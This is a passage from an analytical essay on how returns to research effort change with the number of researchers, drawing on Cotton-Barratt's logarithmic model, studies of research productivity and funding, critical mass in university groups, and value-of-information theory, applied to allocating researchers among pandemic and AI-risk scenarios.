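The slope of the curve, 1/(z ln(y/x)), is the value of one more researcher-year to a community that fixes its whole plan in advance. A community that has already spent z researcher-years without success has learned that D is greater than z. Its next researcher-year is therefore worth 1/(z ln(y/z)), which is the slope divided by the chance of having failed so far.

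| Researcher-years so far | Chance of success by then | Value of one more year in an advance plan | Chance that the next year succeeds, after failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1.4 points | 1.4% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.72 points | 0.80% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.14 points | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.014 points | 0.043% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 0.0029 points | 0.029% |
| 9,000 | 98% | 0.0016 points | 0.11% |

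If a problem is still unsolved after 1,000 years of work, the next year of work is worth three times its value in the advance plan, because that value was based on a two-thirds chance that the problem would already be solved. A community that reviews its division as it goes should therefore move people off an unsolved problem more slowly than the original curve implies.

The last column stops falling at about 3,700 researcher-years and then rises, because someone who is certain that the problem will be solved before 10,000 researcher-years has to become more hopeful as that limit approaches. The rise is an artefact of the sharp upper limit. It disappears under the Pareto distribution, which Cotton-Barratt also considers and which has no upper limit. Under that distribution, the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds always falls as z grows. It equals α/z, where α describes how quickly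 very large difficulties become unlikely. The Pareto distribution also has the odd implications that the problem is certainly solvable and that there is always some real chance of solving it in the next minute.

Cotton-Barratt suggests, as a rough test, that the logarithm applies when nobody can name a tenfold range that has more than a 30% chance of containing the problem's difficulty. The example here narrowly fails, since each of its three tenfold ranges has a probability of one third, but he lets that threshold vary. The logarithm works badly when someone knows that part of the job takes a fixed minimum amount of work. It also works badly when a slow method is certain to succeed at, say, 100,000 researcher-years, because much of the probability is then concentrated at that point.

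The model's logarithm starts only at a lower limit, so the model does not have the infinite slope that ln(x) has at zero. In the example, the first 10 researcher-years achieve nothing.

### From one problem to a whole field

A strategy usually contains many problems. Cotton-Barratt argues that their combined returns will also be roughly logarithmic, in actual results as well as in expectation.

Suppose a field has forty equally valuable problems, of which ten take about 1 researcher-year each, ten take about 10, ten take about 100 and ten take about 1,000. If researchers do the easiest first, the first ten take about 10 researcher-years in total, the next ten 100, the next ten 1,000 and the last ten 10,000. Solving each batch adds as much value as solving the one before but takes ten times as much work. The problems need not be equally valuable if value is unrelated to difficulty, because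 each batch then contains a similar mixture. But if the easy problems tend to be the most valuable, returns diminish faster than logarithmically. The argument also assumes that difficulties range over several factors of ten and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, since such a discovery would make the curve jump.

Researchers can start with the easiest problems only if they know which those are. Cotton-Barratt also considers researchers who know everything and work in order of value per unit of effort, and researchers who know nothing and work equally on all the problems at once. The first group gets roughly logarithmic returns as well. For the second, he used a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. With logarithmic returns, the marginal value would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, but in the spreadsheet it fell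 only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

The gap arises because each solved problem frees effort for those that remain. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, since work in a field usually raises new questions faster than it settles old ones. That seems right for most research, but it also undermines the assumption of a fixed stock of problems, on which the rest of the derivation relies. If early work creates new easy problems, returns could stay high for a long time, and the logarithm would understate them.

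### The data offered for logarithmic returns

If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should grow linearly over time. Cotton-Barratt looks for this pattern in several places. In 1978, Rescher had inferred a logarithmic law after finding that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated steadily while resources grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen roughly linearly despite exponentially growing budgets. Gros (2012), in *Pushing the complexity barrier*, adds that human life expectancy has increased linearly for 170 years. He concludes from this and from 50 years of weather forecasting that results in established fields grow far more slowly than the resources spent.

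Cotton-Barratt also explains the experience curve in manufacturing, where each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage. He assumes that effort put into learning is proportional to production, so under logarithmic returns each doubling yields the same number of improvements. If each improvement cuts costs by a certain percentage, each doubling does too. He applies similar reasoning to household spending, where people buy clean water before a mansion, and wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption.

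The law gives quick estimates. If medical research spending grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life per decade, each 3% increase adds 0.6 months and a doubling adds about 14 months. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) went on to derive a formula for the expected social benefit of a dollar spent on research.

A straight line is weak evidence that returns are logarithmic. Suppose cumulative output were proportional to resources to the power 0.3. While resources grew sevenfold, output would grow by about 80%, and halfway through the period it would be only about 4% below a straight line. Few records of discoveries are accurate enough to detect that gap. But the difference matters for dividing researchers, because with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the power curve would halve the number on C, from ten to five. Other things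 also change over the decades. Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear whether the drug figures are entirely due to low-hanging fruit, and regulators could slow approvals even if drugs were no harder to discover.

Cotton-Barratt also reports a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields and with its square root in new ones. Cotton-Barratt notes that counting first-rate contributors is a doubtful way to measure progress. If the result holds, the square root is the better guide to a strategy that hardly anyone has worked on, and using it would give unlikely scenarios a much smaller share of researchers than using the logarithm would.

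### Fields that get harder over decades

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the broadest measurements of falling research productivity. They published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, but the figures here are from the 2017 working paper.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of some outcome divided by the number of researchers, which it estimates by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers. For the United States as a whole, this measure of research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while economic productivity has grown no faster, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The number of transistors per computer chip has kept doubling about every two years, but this now takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. Other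 ways of counting the whole industry's research spending give factors from 8 to 26, and for Intel alone the factor is 347. Research productivity for crop yields shows a similar decline overall, although under one of the paper's two measures it rose by 1.3% a year for cotton.

Bloom and colleagues also found that each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one by 2006. Research productivity fell at more than 85% of the publicly traded companies in their sample.

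The measured decline in research productivity depends partly on the choice of unit. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in percentages, and notes that a more accurate title would ask whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve. A doubling today adds about three million times as many transistors per chip as a doubling in 1971, and takes 18 times as much research. Measured in transistors, the average researcher has become enormously more productive. Percentages are a sensible unit for economic growth, but a community that wants to prevent a disaster needs to know how much its research changes the probability of disaster, and that may not follow either the percentage or the absolute measure.

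Part of the decline may also reflect a fall in researchers' average ability, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. Dividing by wages corrects for this only if less able researchers are paid less and the average graduate stays equally able. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the fall in ability to the expansion of college education, which is where this correction is weakest. They calculate that accounting for the fall raises the long-run growth rate that standard models predict by a factor of 1.85. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and report similar results when they divide by income per person instead.

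Even if ideas do get harder to find, that doesn't show that a strategy with many people on it is crowded. Bloom and colleagues suggest that models with the following equation fit their evidence:

growth rate of A = α A^(−β) S.

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further growth gets harder as A rises. At any given moment, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, so the equation has no crowding effect. Progress gets harder because of what earlier researchers have already discovered.

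Over a longer period the same equation does produce a bending curve. If researchers put in a total of E researcher-years, the logarithm of A rises by

(1/β) ln(1 + E/c),

where c is larger the further the field had already advanced. This is the curve ln(1 + x/c) again, with c playing the part of work that someone has already done. Suppose 100 people work on a strategy for ten years, putting in 1,000 researcher-years. If c is 10,000, as it might be in an old field, the marginal value at the end is only 9% lower than at the start, and the curve is nearly straight. If c is 100, it is 91% lower. To know which case applies, a community would have to know c for its own strategy, and data on computer chips or maize can't supply it.

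The same task can also become cheaper over time. The Human Genome Project cost about $2.7 billion, and *Below the Surface* (2026) puts today's price of sequencing a genome to research standard at less than $500. This drop in price is compatible with falling research productivity, because sequencing another genome is no longer a discovery. But it means a task that looks expensive in an empty scenario may not stay that way.

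### Scientists who get more money

Other studies examine what happens when one scientist receives more funding. The largest considered here, *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016), covers 12,720 university researchers in Quebec. It compares the grants each received between 1998 and 2012, $8.1 billion across the group, with the papers each published between 2000 and 2013.

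They fitted a line to the logarithm of output against the logarithm of funding. The slope is an elasticity, the percentage change in output associated with a 1% change in funding. A slope below 1 means diminishing returns. The table converts their slopes into the increase in output associated with a doubling of funding. Top-cited papers are the most cited 10% in their subject. The outliers are researchers who influenced the fitted line unusually strongly.

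| Field | Papers, everyone | Papers, without outliers | Top-cited papers, everyone | Top-cited papers, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | +19% | +32% | +18% | +56% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | +25% | +90% | +18% | +133% |
| Social sciences | +14% | +56% | +6% | +30% |

When all researchers are included, returns diminish steeply in every field. But in the natural sciences, leaving out 60 of the 3,142 researchers makes the number of papers almost proportional to funding, and top-cited papers show *increasing* returns. The full data also include the roughly one-fifth of researchers who had no grants. Zero has no logarithm, so it must be replaced with a small number. The slope can depend heavily on the number chosen, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

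The outliers do support the claim of diminishing returns. The 20 best-funded researchers in health received on average 27 times as much funding as the others and published 6 times as much. Their counterparts in the natural sciences received 40 times as much and published 5 times as much. Mongeon and colleagues looked these researchers up and found that most were older and had important administrative duties, and many in the natural sciences were deans or heads of department. Their output might be low relative to their funding because they have little time for research, in which case the same money might go further with a full-time researcher. Mongeon and colleagues note that their data can't establish causes.

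Most of the earlier work they reviewed points the same way. For example, Berg (2010) found that among scientists with grants from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the number of publications appeared to level off as a scientist's funding increased. Nag and colleagues studied 720 American bioscientists and found that a 10% larger laboratory budget went with 7.5% more articles, a much gentler decline in returns than in Quebec.

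In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimated how much productivity differs among researchers, not how quickly returns diminish. They surveyed 4,003 American professors, asking how much salary each would give up for more research money or less administration. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding. From the answers, Bertolotti and colleagues inferred how productive each professor expected to be, and found that within a broad field the researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. They calculate that a better division of the existing money and time could raise total output by about 160%.

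But they assume that each professor has constant returns to scale, so that twice the money and twice the research time produce twice the output. They can't test this assumption with their data. The figures are also based on hypothetical choices and professors' beliefs about themselves, and only about 3% of those invited completed the survey. Bertolotti and colleagues treat the results as plausible upper bounds. The study does suggest that who works on a strategy matters a great deal. If the true ratio were only 5, replacing a researcher near the bottom with one near the top would do as much as adding four more researchers like the one being replaced.

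### Strategies that get more people

A scientist's output per dollar can fall as she receives more grants, even if there are plenty of good problems left, because her working hours stay the same. Adding another scientist to a strategy does add working hours. Diminishing returns to money per scientist are therefore weak evidence of diminishing returns to the number of scientists.

Mongeon and colleagues recommend that funders give smaller grants to more researchers, arguing that scientific output depends mainly on how many researchers are at work. This is good advice only if the additional researchers keep producing. If returns to adding researchers diminished as fast as returns to money appear to, spreading the grants would gain much less.

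The closest thing to direct evidence on how returns change with the number of researchers is mixed. Mongeon and colleagues cite a 1981 study of American universities that found a roughly linear relation between research spending and papers in 11 fields. Large universities spend more partly because they employ more people, so the study suggests that returns to adding researchers are fairly constant. But large universities may also attract better researchers, which would hide diminishing returns. Papers from different universities also cover many different problems, whereas a strategy for one scenario is narrower and should become crowded sooner. The model in which researchers have to keep up with each other predicts diminishing returns, and *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* cites observations by Chu and Evans that appear to agree with it.

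To divide researchers among scenarios, we need to know how much the same strategy would produce with 10 people and with 20. A convincing study would compare a field that expanded suddenly, for reasons unrelated to its prospects, with a similar field that did not. It would also need a better measure than papers, since researchers in a crowded field can keep publishing long after they have stopped learning much. Until someone does this, the belief that returns diminish within a strategy rests mainly on the mechanisms. They are good reasons to expect returns to fall off, but we can't tell from them whether this happens after 5 people or 500.

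### The first people in an empty field

There is even less evidence about the start of the curve. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it fell, and they suggest that ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas. Productivity therefore need not be highest in the earliest years for which there are data. But cancer research was already an established field in 1975, so the finding doesn't show how productive its first researchers were.

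The many pioneers who made great discoveries with little equipment, such as Wollaston with his tea-tray in Peirce's example, are a biased sample of first researchers because their fields survived. Suppose 100 empty fields each get one researcher, and ten of them find something worth 10 while the other ninety find nothing. The ten successes attract colleagues and eventually historians, while the failures are forgotten. Anyone who studies only the founders of existing fields will conclude that a first researcher adds 10, when the average across all 100 is 1.

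That error is large enough to reverse the decision about scenario C. If the first researcher to work on C would add 1 instead of 10, her expected gain falls from 1.0 to 0.1. This is less than the 0.34 she would add elsewhere under the square-root curve, so she should stay where she is.

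## When small efforts achieve nothing

A researcher who achieves nothing in a scenario nobody else is working on may have picked an unproductive scenario, or a promising one where nobody can make progress alone. The second kind has no low-hanging fruit at the start. The first few researchers each add less than those who join later, so marginal returns increase for a while before they diminish.

### Why a curve can start flat

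The simplest cause is a fixed overhead. A secure laboratory for dangerous viruses needs engineers, guards and safety officers before anyone can open a sample. If those jobs occupy 15 people, a staff of 10 produces no science and a staff of 20 produces five people's worth. The strategy's **threshold**, the number of researchers below which it achieves almost nothing, is 15.

Critical mass is a milder cause of increasing returns. A lone researcher achieves something, but each colleague she can talk to makes her more productive. Ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the group more than doubles its output if much of the benefit comes from conversations between pairs.

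Steps that all have to succeed have the same effect. Suppose a vaccine needs three breakthroughs and is useless without all of them. If x researchers divide equally among the three, let each breakthrough have a chance of 1 − exp(−x/60). Taken separately, each has a steep start and diminishing returns. The chance of a vaccine, however, is

(1 − exp(−x/60))³.

Ten people have a 15% chance of any given breakthrough but only a 0.4% chance of all three, which a vaccine requires. Marginal returns increase until the 66th person, when the chance of a vaccine is 30%, and diminish after that. The chance of a vaccine therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

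Nearly every curve has small steps. *‘High-hanging Fruits’ and Coordination* points out that a charity needs a certain amount of money for each additional bed net, and that a curve made of such steps can still flatten overall. The steps matter to a community only when one is too big for a single person or team. The essay gives the example of a street campaign for animals that works only if enough people join, and mentions 3.5% of the population as a threshold for major political change.

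### Nobody, or more than fifteen

Under logarithmic returns, the best division of 100 researchers in the running example was 60, 30 and 10. Suppose the community then learns that C's strategy needs the secure laboratory. The ten people on C achieve nothing, and adding an eleventh wouldn't help. The community should either withdraw all ten or add enough people to bring the total above 15.

To compare the two, let A and B have the square-root curve again. C has the same curve, but only the people beyond the fifteenth count toward it.

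| Researchers on A, B and C | Expected achievement | What one more person would add on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | 62.9 | 0.39, 0.27, 0 |
| 66, 17, 17 | 62.5 | 0.37, 0.36, 0.35 |
| 80, 20, 0 | 67.1 | 0.34, 0.34, 0 |

The 66, 17, 17 division makes the marginal values as close to equal as they can be with whole numbers of people, but it is the worst of the three divisions. Equal marginal values mean only that small moves gain nothing. Moving one person into or out of C makes almost no difference, while moving all 17 out gains 4.6.

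The test can also fail in the other direction. If the stakes in C were four times as high, its weight would be 0.4. The division 80, 20, 0 would still pass, because the first researcher on C would still add nothing. But a division of 50, 13, 37 would achieve 72.0 instead of 67.1. A community that placed its researchers one at a time, each where she added most, would never find this better division, because the first researcher on C would always add more elsewhere.

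It has to compare whole allocations instead. It chooses a set of scenarios to work on, sets aside the people needed to reach each threshold, divides the rest by the rule of equal marginal values and adds up the total value. It then repeats this for every other set. If only C has a threshold, this takes two calculations, but ten scenarios with thresholds would take 1,024.

A quicker check uses average value, which is misleading for someone joining a crowded strategy but suits an effort that only works as a whole. C's average value is highest with 30 people, at 1.3 each. Those people now add about 0.34 each in A and B, so C needs a weight of at least 0.34/1.3, or 0.26. The exact figure is 0.28, because A and B lose more value when the twenty-eighth person leaves than when the first does.

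At that weight, the best number of people on C jumps from zero to 28. At its original weight of 0.1, C should get nobody until the community reaches 690 people, and then it should get 30 at once, all of whom would have to come from A and B. Koopman's result that growth never requires anyone to leave a strategy therefore fails when a strategy has a threshold.

### Critical mass in university groups

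Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, looked for critical mass in Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, which graded the work of university research groups to distribute funding. They compared the average quality of each group's research with the group's size. In most subjects, quality rises with size up to a breakpoint, then rises more slowly or not at all.

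They explain this by the number of colleagues with whom a researcher can usefully work. Up to the breakpoint, a group of N people has a total strength of

aN + bN(N − 1)/2,

where a is what an average member contributes alone and b is what each pair adds by working together. Beyond the breakpoint, the group breaks up into subgroups and most new pairs never form.

Kenna and Berche define critical mass as the group size at which adding a person does as much good as adding one to a large group. If quality is flat beyond the breakpoint, the critical mass is exactly half the breakpoint. They estimate a critical mass of 2 or fewer in pure mathematics, 6 in applied mathematics, 13 in physics and 20 in medical sciences.

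At critical mass, marginal values in the small and the large group are equal. In this model, that is the worst size for the small group, since either building it up or closing it down would raise total output. *The extensive nature of group quality* (2010), another paper on the model, adds that moving people from a large group to one below critical mass raises total output only if enough of them move together. For a group that starts with nobody, the required number is the breakpoint, about 13 people in applied mathematics and 25 in physics. Sending ten applied mathematicians to an empty scenario would therefore lower total output, even though they would produce some work there.

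This isn't evidence of a threshold below which groups achieve nothing. Some groups in applied mathematics and physics had a single member, and the model gives that person a contribution of *a*. A follow-up on statistics departments, *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), says explicitly that the breakpoint it found is where gains slow down, not a minimum size above which quality improves. *Academic research groups* (2015) defends the model but acknowledges that multiple analyses of citation counts have found no evidence of critical mass in the traditional sense, and that some small groups are as good as large ones, or better.

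Good groups also attract staff, so quality may increase size. Kenna and Berche reply that if this were the main mechanism, quality and size would rise together until quality reached its maximum, with no breakpoint before then. Their argument counts against staff attraction as the whole explanation, but it could still account for part of the slope. Their fitted line accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in quality in applied mathematics but only a fifth in nursing. Computer science yields three rival estimates of critical mass, at 6, 16 and 25.

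The data are also thinnest at the start of the curve, the part that matters most for a scenario nobody is working on yet. The smallest chemistry group had ten members, and Kenna and Berche suspect that most smaller ones had already disappeared. The small groups that survive may be unusually good. However, a new strategy may not need a critical mass of its own, because two virologists who move to scenario C can stay in a department of thirty and keep talking to the same colleagues.

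### A threshold in an unknown place

One objection in the replies to ‘High-hanging Fruits’ and Coordination is that a community has to decide based on its *expected* curve. If nobody knows where the threshold is, the sharp step becomes a slope, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty. On this view, the less people know, the less their expected returns will increase.

Suppose C's strategy now achieves nothing until effort reaches a threshold. Crossing the threshold achieves 60, as much as 36 people achieve on A, and further effort adds nothing. A and B keep their square-root curves, and C's weight is again 0.1.

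| What the community knows about C's threshold | Best number on C | Gain over leaving C empty |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 15 | 15 | 0.8 |
| It is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 30 | 0 | 0 |
| It is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 | 4 | 0.5 |

If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 30, returns no longer increase, because each person adds the same one-in-thirty chance of reaching it. That chance is worth only 0.2, while the same person adds 0.34 elsewhere. So C, which was worth 15 people when the community knew the threshold, is worth none when it knows only the range. In the last row, four people have a 30% chance of being enough, so a few are worth sending. Uncertainty can remove increasing returns without providing any low-hanging fruit. The first few people are worth sending only if there is a fair chance that the threshold is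 very low.

For a single all-or-nothing problem, marginal returns increase until total work reaches the problem's most likely difficulty, because up to that point each unit of work is more likely than the last to be the one that solves it. How long this lasts depends on how well people can estimate the difficulty.

Suppose the difficulty follows a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1,000 researcher-years. A spread of 2 means one standard deviation is a factor of two, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the difficulty is between 500 and 2,000 researcher-years.

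| Spread | Returns increase until | Chance of success by then | Chance of success after 100 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 967 researcher-years | 43% | practically zero |
| 2 | 619 | 24% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 299 | 14% | 2% |
| 5 | 75 | 5% | 8% |
| 10 | 5 | 1% | 16% |

If σ is the natural logarithm of the spread, returns stop increasing when the chance of success reaches Φ(−σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That threshold doesn't depend on the median. If people are unsure of the difficulty by a factor of ten, returns diminish once the chance of success passes 1%. Returns can increase over a long stretch only if people know the difficulty almost exactly or if success without the extra work is very unlikely.

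An empty scenario has had no work, so success without extra work is very unlikely, and the scenario always starts in the increasing part of the curve. This hardly matters with a spread of 10, because one person gets through that part in five years, but with a spread of 2 getting through it would take more than 600 researcher-years.

Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for jobs that require a fixed minimum amount of work, which the log-normal argument doesn't cover. His example, in a post that also appeared through the Global Priorities Project, combines a part of unknown difficulty with a repetitive, predictable part of difficulty 1,000. There may then be a large chance that the total difficulty is just above 1,000. Suppose the difficulty of the unknown part is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. The first 1,000 researcher-years achieve nothing, and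 the next 500 bring a 57% chance of success.

Whether to expect a flat start therefore depends on the obstacle. Building and staffing a laboratory consists largely of familiar tasks, so people can estimate the total effort fairly well. Repetition improves the estimate further, which is why Cotton-Barratt thinks it is easier to predict the effort of proofreading a 100,000-word book than that of proofreading one page. When the effort is this predictable, the community should treat the threshold as real and compare packages. When the obstacle is an unanswered question whose difficulty nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten, the log-normal argument applies and returns diminish almost from the start. If a strategy needs the laboratory before anyone can study the question, the curve is flat until the laboratory is ready, and returns diminish after that.

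Convincing examples of large, known thresholds outside construction are hard to find. The reply to ‘High-hanging Fruits’ suggests elections, where everyone knows how many votes a side needs, but adds that each further vote may be harder to win than the one before. Another reply considers a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun that would capture its energy. Orbital hotels and solar plants in space might pay for themselves along the way, so the project may not require a huge investment before any payoff. Useful intermediate products like these can replace one high threshold with a series of smaller ones.

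The best choice also depends on the size of the budget. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, describes someone with a fixed budget who cares only about finishing at least one project. One project has a known cost just within the budget, and another has an uncertain cost that is the same on average. The first is safer because the second may go over budget. But if the budget were a tenth smaller, only the second could succeed. Likewise, a community that can spare only five people should not send them to a scenario known to need 15.

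### The first small amount of information

Much research produces information for someone else's decision, and an economic theorem seems to imply that the first small amount of it is worthless. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when the decision-maker has none. Free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off, so unless no amount of it is useful, its marginal value must rise at some point as the amount grows.

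Suppose a health ministry has to decide how much vaccine to stockpile. The country will need either no doses or one million, with equal probability, and the cost of a mistake is the square of the error in millions. Without research, the ministry stocks half a million and has an expected loss of 0.25. Now a study points to the right answer with probability ½ + θ. The ministry moves its stock up or down by θ million, and its expected loss falls to

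0.25 − θ².

A study with θ = 0.05 takes us a tenth of the way from a coin toss to certainty, but it is worth only a hundredth as much as certainty. This is because weak evidence justifies only a small change to the plan, and a small change to a plan that is already the best available brings very little.

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extended the Radner-Stiglitz theorem and examined when it fails. The theorem requires that the best decision change gradually as information arrives, and that information build up gradually from nothing. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition on how information builds up that is sufficient whatever the decision-maker's preferences.

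In one of Chade and Schlee's counterexamples, every option looks equally good beforehand. Even a faint hint is then enough to decide between them, so the value of information rises in a straight line from zero. In another counterexample, research reveals either the whole truth or nothing. If the ministry's study had a probability θ of establishing the exact need, it would be worth 0.25θ, and the first bit of effort would be worth as much as any later one.

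Small studies are worth less than the theorem suggests when one option is already clearly favoured. If a programme has a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, a funder will go ahead with it. A study that is right less than 60% of the time cannot change that decision, so it has no value.

The first researcher on C could therefore be useless or very useful, depending on what she produces. A year spent slightly improving the estimate of how fast a virus spreads could be as useless as the ministry's faint hint, whereas a year spent looking for the animal that carries it has a small chance of producing a complete answer. Low-hanging fruit in research is more likely to offer that kind of chance.

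Chade and Schlee consider the conditions of their theorem strong, but they doubt that anyone can rule out increasing returns in general. In several well-known economic models, the amount of information is the number of independent observations, and returns diminish. But Chade and Schlee constructed a decision for which each further independent observation is worth more than the last. They also cite a result by Moscarini and Smith that returns to observations eventually diminish if there are finitely many possible states and actions.

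Whether returns diminish also depends on how information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure gives diminishing returns everywhere, while an adversarially chosen measure almost never does. A research community can't choose the more convenient measure, because it is dividing people among scenarios and needs to know how much each person finds out, which doesn't depend on the units of information.

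### Researchers who do not stack

In AI safety, some people argue that returns to effort usually increase. Part of their case is the cost of coordination. Suppose every member of a team works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it on each member of the team to stay informed. A team of n people has

n(40 − n/2)

productive hours a week. This comes to 600 hours for 20 people and 800 for 40, and falls to zero for 80. If a team can do the same work with fewer people who each work longer hours, it saves on meetings, so returns to *hours per person* increase.

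Returns to the *number of people* diminish in this example, and beyond 40 people each newcomer reduces the team's output. The argument supports letting each researcher concentrate on one project, but it gives no reason to expect an empty scenario to need a large team and, if anything, favours small ones. Real organisations avoid the worst of these losses by dividing into departments, as a community does when it divides among scenarios.

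Competition can also make small efforts worthless. If users all adopt the best product, the second-best achieves nothing, and the last bit of effort that moves a product from second to first is worth more than all the rest. This may apply to a group that wants AI companies to adopt its software, but it doesn't apply to most preparation for a catastrophe, where a second-best vaccine still saves lives.

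A different claim concerns research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers there with original ideas are said to be unable to combine their efforts, because each has her own vision of a solution and can't easily contribute to anyone else's. If so, adding people produces more separate attempts but doesn't speed up any of them. If every attempt needs 30 years of work and advanced AI arrives in 20, all of them fail, however many there are.

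This is a minimum number of years, which adding people doesn't shorten, and it doesn't imply a minimum number of people. If the time required varies, each vision has some independent chance of succeeding within 20 years, so the first attempts add the most to the overall chance of success and later ones add less, as with repeated attempts at any hard problem. The case for small efforts is therefore stronger when researchers' work doesn't combine, unless the available time is too short for any of them to succeed.

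Some people doubt that the field has low-hanging fruit, because it lacks a paradigm, meaning a shared set of questions, methods and standards for judging results. In a settled field, a newcomer can find a problem that her colleagues want solved and tell when she has solved it. Without a paradigm, she may work for years on a question that later turns out to be confused. Even her best work may be groundwork that has no effect until it is built on by others, who may never come.

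But some results may be useful even if we don't know which. What the first researchers will achieve is therefore very uncertain, and even a small chance that they frame the right question could be worth a lot if others then take it up. People in the field have guessed that returns are roughly logarithmic, perhaps with increasing marginal returns over the first hundred people, but nobody has measured this.

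The case for a flat start is much stronger when nobody can name a plausible first step. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack those problems, though success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. Likewise, a scenario can have very high stakes and nobody working on it, and the first researcher to take it up may still have nothing useful to do.

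## When the cheap actions are taken, shared, unknown, harmful or better left for later

A scenario can offer excellent first steps and still be the wrong one to assign a researcher to today. Someone may have already taken those steps, or they may help just as much in more likely scenarios. They may also be too hard to find, do harm if a different scenario happens, or be steps that others will take anyway.

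### Work that others have already done

The entry condition uses the slope of the returns curve at zero, which applies only if nobody has worked on the strategy before. Suppose scenario C has the square-root curve, but a government laboratory has already done two researchers' worth of work on it. The first person the community sends then counts as the third researcher. She adds 3.2 instead of 10 if C happens, so her expected gain falls from 1.0 to 0.32. Her expected gain where she is now is 0.34, so she should stay.

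Two researchers' worth of work is easy to overlook, especially if it was done in another country or called something else. A planner should therefore value the best action still available rather than the best one already taken. A field's early successes are good evidence that its returns were high at first, but they also mean that people have already used up some of the best opportunities.

Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, argued that research on when very general AI systems (AGI) will arrive had reached diminishing returns. Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI at the time, thought this research was originally meant in part to show that AGI was not a crazy thing to talk about. Surveying AI researchers was valuable for that purpose when nobody had done it properly for decades. By 2022 there were credible surveys, a book on the subject by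 a co-author of the leading AI textbook, and serious mentions in government reports. He thought people who still weren't persuaded were unlikely to be moved by slightly more of the same. The remaining work was mostly to raise confidence, refine definitions and reconcile forecasts that differed with the wording of the question.

Brundage estimated that people had spent at least dozens of person-years on timelines, and possibly thousands. Since he didn't know how much work was under way, he left open how large a cut he was recommending.

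Whether the easy forecasting work is finished also depends on what the forecasts are for. One commenter on his post thought it was useful to know whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was 1% or more than 10%, but cared much less whether it was one third or two thirds. Another pointed out that some very expensive projects are worthwhile only if AGI arrives within ten years. Doubling that probability justifies spending twice as much on them, so a funder might still pay well for a better forecast.

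Two years later Brundage changed his mind. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he wrote that most policymakers won't act unless they think a situation is urgent, and he saw a "huge opportunity" for more non-profit work on assessing and forecasting AI progress. The old surveys still existed, so the easy work done by 2022 didn't need repeating. But he now thought it mattered a lot that some people remained unpersuaded, which had seemed minor to him in 2022. A planner who decides that a field has no easy work left should record the date and purpose of that judgement, because it can become obsolete as time passes or the purpose changes.

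### Actions that help in every scenario

Suppose action X is worth 10 whichever scenario happens, while action Y is worth 40 if C happens and nothing otherwise. If C has a 10% probability, X has an expected value of 10 and Y has an expected value of 0.1 × 40 = 4. Someone preparing for C would rank Y first, but a community that can take only one of these actions should choose X unless C's probability rises above 25%.

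X is still no reason to send anyone to C, because it would be just as valuable if C were impossible, and a researcher on A could do it. This is easy to miss because X takes little effort and is valuable if C happens. To catch the mistake, the planner can set C's probability to zero and remove every action that is still worth doing from the reasons for assigning people to C.

In the pandemic example, C's five best tasks might look like this, if each takes one researcher.

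| Task | Value if A | Value if B | Value if C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile masks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Monitor sewage for new viruses | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Train hospitals to isolate patients | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Freeze samples of C's viruses | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Test existing drugs on C's viruses | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

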